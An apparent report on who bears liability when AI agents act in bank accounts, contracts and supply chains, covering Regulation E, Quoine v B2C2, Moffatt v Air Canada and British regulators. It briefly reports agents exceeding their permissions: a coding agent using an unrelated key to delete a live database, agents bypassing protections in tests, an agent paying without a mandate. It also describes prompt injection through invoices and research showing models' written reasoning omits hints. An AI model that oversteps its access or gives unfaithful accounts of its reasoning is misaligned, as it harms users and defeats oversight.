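Regulation E does not protect a consumer from transfers by "a person" to whom she gave access. In the official commentary's example, a co-worker takes more than the customer allowed, and the customer is fully liable until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. An agent that buys an unwanted shirt looks much like the co-worker. *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026) accordingly describes a shared password as a transfer of liability to the customer.

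But the regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so an AI agent is not one. A bank could reply that the company running the agent is the person, or that the agent is only a tool and the customer made the payment herself. Either argument would probably leave her with the loss. She has a better case if a criminal steals the password from the agent's provider, because she never gave the criminal access.

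Business customers in the United States have less protection, but Article 4A also requires the bank to follow any written restriction the customer has placed on its payments. A restriction that appears only in the agent's instructions would not bind the bank. If the importer's agreement with its bank allows payments only to listed suppliers, and the bank pays someone else, the bank will find it much harder to charge the importer for that payment.

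British law treats a payment as authorised if the customer consented to it or to a series of payments that includes it. Pinsent Masons' *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like* gives the example of a user who lets an agent spend £100 a month. The user has not authorised any particular purchase, so it is unclear which purchases are unauthorised. The law firm thinks liability could fall on the user, the developer, the payment company or the merchant. It suggests that regulators might ask first whether the user authorised the agent and then whether each purchase fell within the limits.

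A British bank also cannot rely on its login records alone, because the use of the right credentials does not necessarily prove that the customer authorised the payment. The bank may instead argue that the customer was grossly negligent in giving an agent the password. Courts have yet to settle whether this is gross negligence, and the answer may change as the practice becomes normal.

British banks must also usually check two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a fingerprint, but an agent can't provide a fingerprint. Pinsent Masons suggests that customers could instead link an agent once and receive a token limited in time and scope, which would apply the principle of least privilege to payments. It also expects regulators to extend the rules on refunding fraud victims to cases where a fraudster deceives the agent rather than the customer.

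At a hearing in June 2026, US congressman Bill Foster asked whether the law was certain enough for payments that go wrong because of an agent (Bank Policy Institute, *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection*, 2026). Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect litigation.

### Agents inside American bank accounts

These questions became urgent in autumn 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* (Axios, 22 October) that major American banks had found outside agents operating in customers' accounts. Most of the agents had logged in with passwords customers had given them. Unnamed sources said some had also contacted call centres or tried to act in ways that seemed independent of their users' instructions.

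The evidence for that last claim is thin. Mills gave no number of cases or amount of money, and Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately verify the detections. A bank also cannot normally see what a customer told their agent. Mills's sources said many banks could not tell whether a customer had directed an agent's activity, so a bank that thinks an agent went too far is often guessing unless the customer complains.

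The banks had begun to act before the report. On 13 October JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not give every outside agent access. *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) reports that the bank refuses agents that use customers' passwords but supports data sharing that customers authorise through approved services. Within a week Citi, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab had also said that outside agents could not move customers' money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). All four still let authorised services read balances. Bank of America was also writing liability rules with companies that develop agents.

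Banks then changed their terms. 송 (2026) reports in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* that Citi now treats everything an outside agent does as the customer's own act, even if someone has hacked the agent. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) announced a section on outside AI tools that took effect on 24 November. Its central point, quoted by Faisal (2026) in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, is that the bank will treat an agent's instructions as "initiated and authorized directly by you". The section also covers business banking, so it would apply to an importer with an account there.

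These terms may protect the banks less than they appear to. American law does not let consumers sign away their rights under Regulation E, so Citi's clause on hacked agents looks especially open to challenge. Regulation E does not protect businesses. California is now examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses from AI agents to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

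### Whether banks should block outside agents

The best argument for blocking agents is that an agent given a customer's password just to read a balance can also empty the account, and the bank's records will show the customer's name. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, argues that neither the customer nor the broker can fully control what an outside agent does with a login (InternetUA's *Необхідні обмеження. Банки США блокують ШІ-агентам доступ до фінансових рахунків клієнтів* (2026)). Schwab was blocking dozens of attempts a week, which is few for a firm of its size, but a single payment to the wrong account may be impossible to recover.

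Banks also worry about criminals. Hong cites a research note about three open-source agents that allegedly worked together to break into at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 card records from two of them. Those agents belonged to the attackers, so we can learn little from the case about customers' own assistants, but it gives banks a reason to distrust any software they cannot identify.

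But many customers already rely on agents. PYMNTS found that 37% of heavy AI users treated AI as their main tool for managing their finances. If a bank blocks their agents, customers may switch to ones that imitate a person more closely, which would make the bank's records even less reliable.

Banks have commercial motives as well. A consultant quoted in American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* warns that customers may open their agent instead of the bank's app. An agent could also keep moving savings to whichever bank pays the most interest. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, notes that several large banks tightened their terms while building their own assistants. JPMorgan has one that moves spare cash, and Schwab has one called Charley. A bank's safety concerns can be genuine even when they suit its business, but regulators should ask whether its own agent has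 to meet the same conditions as outside agents.

Some firms let agents act within limits. The German bank Scalable Capital lets customers connect ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, but the customer has to approve each trade, and the assistants cannot make payments or withdraw money. The American broker Robinhood gives agents separate accounts with limits and a kill switch, though the customer bears the risk, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. An expert quoted there wants banks to send all agents through one controlled "choke point". Meta and the software company Sierra are developing a standard called Poppy that would let a personal agent identify itself and show that it has the customer's permission.

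Banks therefore seem right to refuse agents that log in with a customer's password, but a permanent ban on agents that identify themselves and have limited permissions is harder to justify. Such an agent could prepare a payment and leave the customer to approve it in the bank's app. For now, the importer should ask its bank for a separate credential for each agent, with the limits written into the bank agreement, and never give any agent the manager's password.

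### What an auditor can conclude

Suppose the importer has done all this, and an auditor examines a disputed payment. If the log's fingerprints match the copies held outside the firm, nobody has altered the entries since those copies were made. If the payment entry carries the purchasing agent's signature, the entry came from something that held that agent's key. The auditor can then compare the amount, time and type of action with the mandate to see whether the payment broke it.

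Someone checking an agent's log cannot tell from the log alone whether it is complete. An agent that paid by another route may have left no entry, so the checker also needs the bank statement, which the agent cannot edit. If the statement lists 412 payments and the log lists 409, someone has to explain the other three. The log also cannot prove that the agent's information was true, because the agent may have read an incorrect stock record. An entry for an alert at 9.39 does not prove that the manager saw it, or that the one minute between the alert and the payment was long enough to stop the payment.

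The auditor also needs the original documents, because an outsider may have planted instructions in them, which is known as prompt injection. An invoice might contain a hidden instruction to pay a different account. Guda and colleagues reduced this danger by extracting only the necessary fields from each document and passing those to the model, but a planted value could still get through in one of those fields. An auditor who has only the extracted fields may never find out where the value came from.

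An agent's own explanation is much weaker evidence than its log. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions and, when a hint changed a model's answer, checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. Newer models may do better or worse, but an auditor cannot tell an honest account from an incomplete one by reading it.

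Some firms are legally required to give accurate reasons for their decisions. American lenders, for example, must tell a refused applicant which factors they actually considered, as Guda and colleagues explain. A lender that passes on its agent's explanation without checking it could break that rule even if the refusal was sound.

The auditor can learn more by running the decision again with one fact changed. Suppose the agent's stated reason for choosing a supplier was fast delivery. She gives the same agent the same quotes 50 times, then another 50 times with that supplier's delivery taking a week longer. If the agent picks the supplier 45 times in the first set and 44 in the second, delivery speed probably had little to do with the choice. The test needs the same version of the model and the same information, so the importer has to keep a record of both. Even then, the test measures how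 the agent tends to choose and cannot prove what happened in the original decision.

In the importer's dispute, the auditor could therefore report that the purchasing agent left the manager's restriction out of its message to the search agent and then paid $4,800 without a mandate, but she could not say why it left the restriction out.

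## How the law attributes an agent's acts to the firm

The auditor can show that the medicines importer's software ordered 400 packs of an antibiotic against the purchasing manager's instructions. Whether the importer has to pay for them depends on attribution, the legal step of treating an act by software as the act of a person or firm.

Courts and legislators have mostly been willing to attribute an agent's acts to the firm. They disagree much more about what the firm then owes, because some legal duties require a result and others require only reasonable care.

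### Why software cannot be a legal agent

In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, called the principal, and can change the principal's legal position. A buyer who signs a purchase contract for a company binds the company, but she also has her own duties. If she disobeys her instructions, the company can claim its loss from her, and a supplier may be able to sue her for claiming authority she did not have.

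An AI agent cannot owe such duties because it is not a legal person. Solicitors Journal explains that only a legal person, such as a human being or a company, can be sued, pay damages or form a legally relevant intention. Anyone who suffers a loss therefore has to find a person or company to sue. When an AI-powered investment strategy led to litigation in England in 2020, the claims concerned the investment manager and its counterparty.

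Courts may still borrow from the law of agency. The law firm Baker McKenzie distinguishes actual authority, which the principal gives to the agent, from apparent authority, which arises when the principal's words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe the agent is authorised. Because the supplier never saw the manager's instruction not to order, the instruction limited only the software's actual authority. If the importer had paid for earlier orders placed through the same login, the supplier could argue that the importer had made the software look authorised.

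### Statements, tools and statutes

The simplest way to attribute an AI system's output to a firm is to treat it as the firm's own words. *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (Moody, 2026) describes a case in which Google's AI-written search summaries falsely linked two publishers to scams. The Regional Court of Munich held that the summaries were Google's own content, unlike a list of links to other people's pages, and issued a temporary injunction. A court could likewise treat a price or an order that an AI agent sends in the importer's name as the importer's own statement.

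A court can also treat the software as a tool. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), a driver made a contract with a car park by taking a ticket from a machine, without dealing with an employee. The machine was only the means by which the company made its offer. The comparison with an AI agent is imperfect, because a ticket machine offers everyone the terms its owner chose, while an agent chooses the supplier, quantity and date, but the importer knows the agent will make these choices when it gives it the job.

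A firm may be responsible for what its AI "tool" does even if the tool does not share the firm's permissions. Baker McKenzie describes an American case in which an online marketplace sued the developer of an AI browser agent that had entered customers' accounts. At a preliminary stage, the court rejected the argument that the agent necessarily inherited the customers' permission to use the site. The court's order is on hold during an appeal. If the decision stands, the importer could be bound by an order its agent placed on a website the agent had no right to enter.

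The third route is a statute. The American E-SIGN Act of 2000 covers "electronic agents", which are programs that start or respond to transactions without a person reviewing each one at the time. A court cannot refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act removes the objection that no human took part, but leaves the court to decide when an agent's action is attributable to that person.

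### Quoine v B2C2

The best-known judgment on contracts between programs comes from Singapore. In 2017 the trading firm B2C2 used a program to buy and sell cryptocurrencies on an exchange run by Quoine. The program based its prices on other orders on the exchange. Its programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, in case there were too few orders. One ether was then worth about 0.04 bitcoin.

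That April, a fault in Quoine's systems left the exchange with very few orders. The exchange's software calculated that some customers who had borrowed to trade could no longer cover their loans, and automatically bought ether on their behalf. B2C2's program sold them about 309 ether, worth some 12 bitcoin, for roughly 3,090 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms made completed trades irreversible.

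Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because of unilateral mistake. A contract can fail on this ground if one side was mistaken about its terms and the other side knew. But programs had made these contracts, and a program has no knowledge or beliefs, so the judges had to decide whose state of mind counted.

In Quoine v B2C2 (2020), the majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal looked to the programmer's knowledge, because the programs were deterministic and could only carry out what their programmers had decided. The majority asked whether B2C2's programmer had written in the fallback price knowing that only a mistaken buyer would accept it, and intending to profit from the mistake. It found that the programmer had chosen the price to protect B2C2 when market data ran out. The trades therefore stood, and Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling them.

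The majority also held that the customers had been mistaken about the circumstances rather than the terms, because they had assumed that the exchange would work normally. The importer would face the same difficulty with its 400 packs. Its manager wrongly assumed that her software would not place an order, but the terms of the order were clear.

One judge, Lord Mance, dissented. He thought the court should ask what a reasonable trader would have concluded on learning of the trades. Anyone who saw a price 250 times the market rate would have realised something had gone badly wrong, so he would have allowed Quoine to reverse the trades.

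The majority's approach is hard to apply to an AI agent, and Solicitors Journal notes that the case did not deal with software whose output can vary. Nobody programmed the decision to order 400 packs. The engineers who trained the model did not know of the importer, and the purchasing manager who set the task had forbidden the order. The manager is probably the nearest equivalent to B2C2's programmer, because she decided what the agent was for, but her intentions are little help in interpreting an order she did not expect.

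### An order the importer never wanted

The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, drafted by the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) for countries to adopt, contains a rule better suited to such software. According to Reed and colleagues, it makes the user of an automated contracting system responsible for the system's transactions unless the other party knew, or ought to have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way.

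A court would then consider what the supplier should have noticed when the order arrived, rather than search for a programmer's state of mind. This is close to Lord Mance's approach and works as well for an unpredictable AI agent as for a fixed program. The two approaches can lead to different results when the order is obviously odd.

| Order from the importer's agent | Reasoning of the *Quoine* majority | UNCITRAL rule |
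|---|---|---|
| 400 packs at the usual price, although the manager had said not to order | The importer is bound | The importer is bound, because the supplier had no reason to suspect a mistake |
| 40,000 packs, a hundred times the usual quantity, which the supplier's software accepts at once | The importer is probably bound, unless whoever set up that software meant to profit from such mistakes | The importer can probably escape, because the supplier ought to have realised |
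| 40,000 packs, which a sales manager recognises as a mistake and accepts anyway | The importer has a good case, because a person knew | The importer can escape |

The table leaves out other legal arguments, such as authority, but the UNCITRAL rule seems better for the middle case. The supplier can add a "Did you mean 40,000?" prompt for almost nothing, whereas the importer may not discover the error until the lorries arrive. Under this rule, the importer still pays for its agent's plausible mistakes, which it can prevent more easily than the supplier can.

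A model law has no force until a country enacts it. In the meantime, the importer can get most of the benefit through its supply contracts. For example, a clause could provide that no order above 1,000 packs binds either side until a named manager confirms it. Such a clause would not have stopped the order for 400 packs, so the importer also needs the limits on its agents' access described earlier.

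### When an agent's mistake harms someone

Contracts bind the people who agree to them. Tort law, which deals with civil wrongs, covers harm more generally, and a claimant usually has to prove that somebody was careless. *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) shows that a court can treat a chatbot's words as the firm's own and then ask whether the firm took enough care over them.

After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to another page on the site, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction afterwards, but Air Canada refused.

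Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it a "remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything there. It also found that the customer, Moffatt, had no reason to think one part of the site was more accurate than another.

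The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on to their loss. It awarded damages of 650.88 Canadian dollars, plus interest and fees. Aldridge and Krawciw use the ruling as one of three real cases in their study of AI governance failures. The ruling is good evidence of how judges react to the argument that the software was responsible, but a small-claims decision does not bind other courts. Air Canada lost partly because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A firm with thorough tests and a prompt correction process might have had a defence.

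California passed a statute in 2025 that adopts part of this reasoning. According to Baker McKenzie, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the claimant's own fault.

Suppose the importer's agent tells a Californian hospital that a medicine can stay at room temperature for a week. The hospital leaves it out, and $20,000 worth spoils. The importer cannot avoid the claim by arguing that its agent acted alone. It could still argue that a power cut would have spoiled the medicine anyway, that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the error, or that the hospital ignored the instructions on the box. If the court found the hospital 30% responsible, the importer would owe $14,000. The foreseeability defence could bring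 back some arguments about autonomy, since a firm will often say it could not foresee the error because the agent chose its own steps.

### The UK legal statement

English law has no equivalent statute. The fullest account of how it would treat such a claim is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce on harms that nobody caused deliberately. The Taskforce, a group of legal experts supported by the Ministry of Justice, consulted on a draft in January and February 2026 and published the final version on 7 July. The statement is not law, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

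The Taskforce concluded that English law can deal with most AI harms without special legislation. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) lists contract, negligence, product liability, misrepresentation and defamation among the existing grounds for a claim. A business cannot escape responsibility just because a chatbot produced the false information, which matches the result in *Moffatt*.

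The Taskforce reached this conclusion even though, according to CMS's *UKJT consultation*, its draft defined AI as autonomous technology with an unpredictable relationship between input and output, opaque reasoning and limited user control. The final version kept most of the draft's position.

When an employee carelessly harms someone at work, the employer is usually liable, even if it chose, trained and supervised her well. Solicitors Journal reports the Taskforce's view that this rule, called vicarious liability, is difficult to apply directly to AI systems, although an employer may be liable for an employee's careless use of AI.

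If a clerk at the importer carelessly gave a hospital the wrong storage temperature, the hospital would need to prove only the clerk's carelessness. If an AI agent gave the same answer, there might be no employee at fault. The hospital would then have to prove that the importer was careless in choosing, setting up or checking the agent, and the importer holds most of the evidence. A firm could therefore make itself harder to sue for the same mistake by replacing a clerk with software.

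Non-delegable duties, such as an employer's duty to provide a safe workplace, might fill part of this gap. A firm that owes such a duty remains liable if it gives the work to a contractor who does it carelessly. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the final statement expands the draft's analysis of how these duties apply to AI harms. The doctrine fits human contractors more easily than software, since a claimant normally has to show that the contractor was careless and software cannot be careless in the legal sense. A court could avoid this problem by asking whether the work met the standard required of a careful person.

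### Duties to achieve a result and duties to take care

Reed and colleagues distinguish regulatory duties to achieve a specified outcome from duties to use care and skill in reducing risks. Under an outcome duty, the reason for a failure is in theory irrelevant. Data protection law and British financial regulation largely impose outcome duties, while the rules on harmful content on online platforms mostly require care.

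Suppose the importer holds delivery records that name patients, and its agent uses those records to plan advertising. Data protection law generally forbids using personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for, so the importer has broken the rule however carefully it tested the agent. If the law required only reasonable care to prevent misuse, good tests and prompt monitoring might be a complete defence.

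Reed and colleagues argue that a firm cannot use an agent's autonomy to escape an outcome duty in data protection. The law places responsibility on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. When a firm deploys an AI agent to make those choices, it has made a decision about them, so the agent's choices are part of the firm's own decision.

The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected of fraud, and it recovered money from them in ways that did serious and lasting damage. The authority tried to separate the system's acts from its own. It blamed a poorly understood AI model and argued that it had not broken the ban on discriminatory profiling because no human had personally decided to discriminate.

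The Dutch data protection regulator took the position that an organisation that deploys a decision-making system and acts on its output takes on regulatory responsibility for the result. A parliamentary inquiry supported this position in its December 2020 report, and the government resigned over the wider benefits scandal the following month.

The Dutch decision is strong evidence against the defence that no human decided. But the system only produced scores, and officials then pursued the families, so people had many chances to notice the pattern. A firm whose AI agent both scored applicants and recovered the money could truthfully claim that even fewer people were involved. That would be a worse defence, because the firm would have removed the people who might have stopped the harm.

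### How guidance softens a strict duty

Outcome duties are less strict in practice than they look. Reed and colleagues describe how a regulator publishes compliance guidance, then states or implies in its enforcement policy that a firm which followed the guidance will usually only have to prevent the failure from recurring. Most of the guidance concerns governance, such as risk assessments and monitoring, which can reduce risk but never eliminate it. The regulator then finds it hard to justify a severe penalty for an isolated failure.

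Reed and colleagues call the resulting standard "due diligence". It demands rather more than reasonable care but less than a guarantee. The British data protection regulator, for example, uses stronger powers as problems become more frequent or severe, although it can use them immediately in serious cases. If the importer's agent misused ten delivery records once, the regulator might accept a correction. It would probably respond more strongly if the agent misused records every week and nobody checked.

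Duties of care can also contain stricter parts. The EU AI Act mostly requires a firm using a high-risk system to take care, so the firm must monitor the system but need not guarantee that no harm will occur. However, Reed and colleagues regard the duty to suspend a system that may present a risk as absolute. On that reading, a firm that monitored reasonably well would still break the law if it found such a risk and did not suspend the system.

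This softening probably makes strict duties more workable for AI agents, since a firm that faced a heavy penalty for every unpredictable error might avoid even beneficial uses. But firms may aim to satisfy the guidance instead of preventing the harm. Guidance on AI agents needs frequent revision to limit this risk, because a procedure that was adequate for last year's agent may be useless for one with access to a bank account.

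### What British regulators now expect

The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces British consumer law, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* in March 2026. According to this guidance, a business is responsible for an AI agent's acts just as it is for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplies the agent. Fines for breaking consumer law can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

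Under the CMA's comparison, consumer law treats software like staff, although the law of negligence still treats them differently. An online pharmacy whose agent wrongly refuses refunds could not defend itself to the CMA by saying that no employee had made a mistake. The CMA also expects businesses to test their agents, have someone with suitable experience review the agents' work, and act quickly when something goes wrong. Such precautions would probably influence a penalty.

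On 30 October 2026 the CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Information Commission and the communications regulator Ofcom issued a joint statement through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). It concerns personal AI agents, which act for members of the public. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026) describes the statement as covering "how existing legal and regulatory frameworks apply to personal AI agents". The regulators intend to work together as use of these agents grows. In a joint letter published on 16 November (DRCF, 2026), they told ministers what they expect of firms that bring personal agents to market.

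Personal agents matter to the importer mainly when its customers use them. A pharmacist might soon have one place her orders, and it would then be up to the importer to notice if the agent asked for 40,000 packs. For its own agents, the importer has to consult the general rules and each regulator's guidance.

The Information Commission has been the most direct about autonomy. One of its directors said in October that the autonomy of AI agents "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (quoted in Neely, 2026, *AI agents*). The regulator was making enquiries about AI agents that had reportedly bypassed protections and reached outside systems during tests, but it had not found anyone in breach or imposed penalties. It also acknowledged that the way developers train large models makes it technically challenging to comply with data protection law, and it opened a call for evidence on agents.

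American officials have taken a similar position. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has refused to treat AI agents as independent actors. Regulators therefore broadly agree that a firm cannot blame its agent. It is less certain how they will treat a firm that took every precaution they recommended and still had an accident.

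### Acts that nobody could foresee

A careful firm might reasonably object that it should not be held responsible for an act it could not have predicted. Reed and colleagues give this objection some support. They cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who thinks that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system can be explained. They also point out that a person's legal responsibility for human agents or faulty machines depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions the person took, so it is not absolute.

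The usual argument for holding the firm liable is that it chose to deploy the agent and takes the gains. Suppose an agent saves an importer $30,000 a year but causes outsiders an average of $50,000 a year in harm. If the importer does not have to compensate them, it will keep using the agent, even though the harm exceeds the savings. If it does have to pay, it has a reason to restrict the agent or find a better one. The importer can also insure against the risk and spread the cost across its business more easily than a pharmacist who has lost a week's stock.

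The reply is weaker where the firm had little choice. 5RB's *‘Liability for AI Harms’ Legal Statement published* lists potential liability for not using AI among the subjects the UK Taskforce considered. If courts start to expect firms to use agents because agents make fewer mistakes than clerks, it will be harder to argue that a firm freely accepted the risk of deploying one. Much of the gain may also go to customers through lower prices.

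Much of the disagreement is about how precisely a firm has to foresee the harm. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left paraffin lamps around an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in, causing an explosion in which he was badly burned. The House of Lords held the workers' employer liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

The same reasoning would apply to many of the strange things AI agents do. Brinsa describes an incident in April 2026 at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a login problem in a test environment. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. The loss of a database is an obvious risk when software can reach a key that can delete it, even though nobody could have predicted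 that exact sequence of events. Giving the key narrower permissions would have been an easy precaution.

The objection is much stronger when even the kind of harm was unforeseeable. If ten wholesalers' agents respond to the same rumour and together create a shortage, each wholesaler may have tested its own agent properly and still had no way of knowing how the others would behave. A pharmacist would struggle to show that any one wholesaler had been careless.

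Some lawyers would avoid these arguments by imposing strict liability, which makes a firm pay for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. Solicitors Journal reports that a Singapore government discussion paper of May 2026 considered this option by analogy with *Rylands v Fletcher*, a Victorian English case about dangerous things that escape from someone's land. Strict liability gives victims more certainty, but it may discourage firms from using helpful agents, and it treats careful and careless firms alike.

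Agents can also be compared to animals. In common-law countries, the keeper of a domesticated animal is typically liable only if the keeper was at fault or knew it was dangerous, while the keeper of a wild animal may be liable regardless. An agent that only suggests tariff codes would count as domesticated, and one that can empty a bank account might count as wild. The analogy is useful because it ties liability to the powers a firm gives its agent, which the firm can control even though it often cannot control the agent's exact behaviour.

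Separating compensation from punishment also helps. If the importer's agent overcharges a pharmacist through a bizarre error, the importer should return the extra money, because it has no right to keep it. A fine for the same error is hard to justify unless the importer neglected a precaution it knew or should have known about. If the importer had to compensate someone for a fault in the underlying model, it could try to recover the money from the agent's supplier.

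## Dividing accountability among managers, suppliers and the AI system

An importer that compensates someone for its AI agent's mistake may find that other companies helped cause it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. AIhub explains that responsibility in a complex organisation spreads across so many people that nobody seems accountable for the result. The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) applies the idea to the chain of companies behind an AI agent.

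Suppose the medicines importer buys 400 packs of an injectable antibiotic for $20,000. The supplier's scanned data sheet gives a storage range of 2 to 8°C. The agent misreads the 8 as 28 and books an ordinary lorry with no temperature logger. After two hot days on the road, the medicine has lost much of its strength. A patient who receives it becomes seriously ill, and a court values her injury at $80,000, which brings the total loss to $100,000.

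| Party | What it knew | What it did not know | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its model sometimes misreads numbers in poor scans | That anyone used the model to read storage temperatures | Improve the model or publish a specific warning |
| Integrator | It had tested its product only on clean digital files | How often the model misread scans, and that this importer relied on them | Compare each temperature with the medicine's official storage conditions |
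| Importer | Its supplier sent poor scans | That the model had trouble with them | Have a person check the temperature |

Reed and colleagues cite two legal scholars, Fraser and Suzor, who argue that a party can coherently be accountable only if it has knowledge and control at the same time. Here, each company could have prevented the loss but did not know a fact that would have given it reason to act.

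Real chains can be much longer. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started with 36 model developers and searched public documents for their links to other organisations. They found about 9,700 organisations, or about 4,500 after removing those that rarely appeared. The map leaves out private deals, so an importer could not rely on it to find every company behind its agent.

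A party can be at fault for a harm even when many others were involved. OpenAI's *Practices for governing agentic AI systems* notes that people could often have prevented a harm at several different stages. The integrator could have asked its customers what documents they used, and the importer could have asked what the integrator had tested. If neither asked, the law still has to determine who is liable.

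### Making the importer answer for everything

British regulators hold the deploying firm responsible, and Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* reports that they will not accept "my agent did it" as a defence. This is convenient for the patient, who may never have heard of the integrator or the developer. It could also improve the software. An importer that has to pay $100,000 for a misread temperature will pay more for a product that reads scans reliably, and a supplier that refuses to discuss its tests will lose customers. In theory, this puts commercial pressure on the developer even if no court orders it to pay.

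In practice, the pressure can weaken at each link in the supply chain. Reed and colleagues think suppliers keep knowledge of risks to themselves mostly to protect commercial confidentiality. A supplier may also not know that it has created a risk. The importer can ask for information in its contract, but it has to know what to ask for, and it had no reason to ask about scans unless it already suspected they were a problem.

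Suppliers' contracts weaken the pressure further. The contract-data company TermScout reported in 2025 that 88% of the AI suppliers it examined capped their own liability, while only 38% capped the customer's. The standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic have typically limited the supplier's liability to roughly what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, with some exceptions. If the importer pays its integrator $1,500 a month under a similar clause, it can recover at most $18,000 of the $100,000. A clause excluding indirect losses might reduce that amount.

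English courts can strike out an unreasonable exclusion in a supplier's standard terms, but the importer would have to sue to find out whether its contract contained one. A medicines wholesaler may have to accept the terms on the supplier's website, while a large bank can negotiate better ones. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* that the FCA is also concerned about financial firms' dependence on these suppliers.

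Suppliers accept some risks. Several large developers promise to defend business customers against claims that a model's output infringes copyright. They probably offer this because they control the training data, can estimate the cost and need to reassure customers. They know much less about what an agent might do with a customer's medicines, so a similar promise about agents' actions would be harder to price.

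The importer should be the first to answer to the patient and the regulator. But if the law holds only the importer accountable, the companies that could fix the software at the lowest cost may have little reason to do it.

### Making named managers answer

A fine on a company comes out of its owners' money, and the manager who took the risk may already have left with a bonus. Britain tried to deal with this after the financial crisis. According to the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the regime began in 2016, when confidence in financial regulation was low, to reduce harm by holding individuals accountable.

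Financial firms must give their most senior managers defined responsibilities, recorded in each manager's Statement of Responsibilities. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that regulators can act against a manager if the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area and the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regulator has to prove this failure, so a bad result can make the firm liable without making the manager liable.

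No single post covers AI. The chief operations officer is usually responsible for technology and the chief risk officer for the firm's overall risk controls. But Addleshaw Goddard thinks it unlikely that the head of insurance claims, for example, could avoid responsibility for an AI claims agent by saying that it belongs to either of them. The regime would not cover the medicines importer, though EU law already requires a medicines wholesaler to name a "responsible person" for proper storage and transport.

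Regulators have rarely fined senior managers under the regime. The best-known cases concerned personal conduct. Barclays' chief executive paid £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower, and the chief executive of the payments company Wise paid £350,000 in 2024 after failing to tell the FCA about a tax problem.

The most useful precedent for AI is the computer failure at the bank TSB in April 2018. TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new system that another company in its group had built and ran, and many customers could not use their accounts properly. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised the supplier adequately, and in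 particular that he had not properly questioned the supplier's assurances that it was ready.

The importer's director would face similar criticism if she accepted the integrator's claim that its product was "ready for pharmaceutical use" without asking what that meant. But the TSB system was conventional, and the bank could test it before launch. No case has yet decided how much a manager must know about an agent that may act differently each time.

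### Reasonable steps for an unpredictable system

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard gives the example of a manager who approves an AI tool after good tests, knowing that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly and that nobody can remove this risk completely. The tool cuts the time to reach a decision from a month to two days. Customers get the same result as before in 95% of cases, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly and causes serious harm. The firm sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable but considers the matter arguable.

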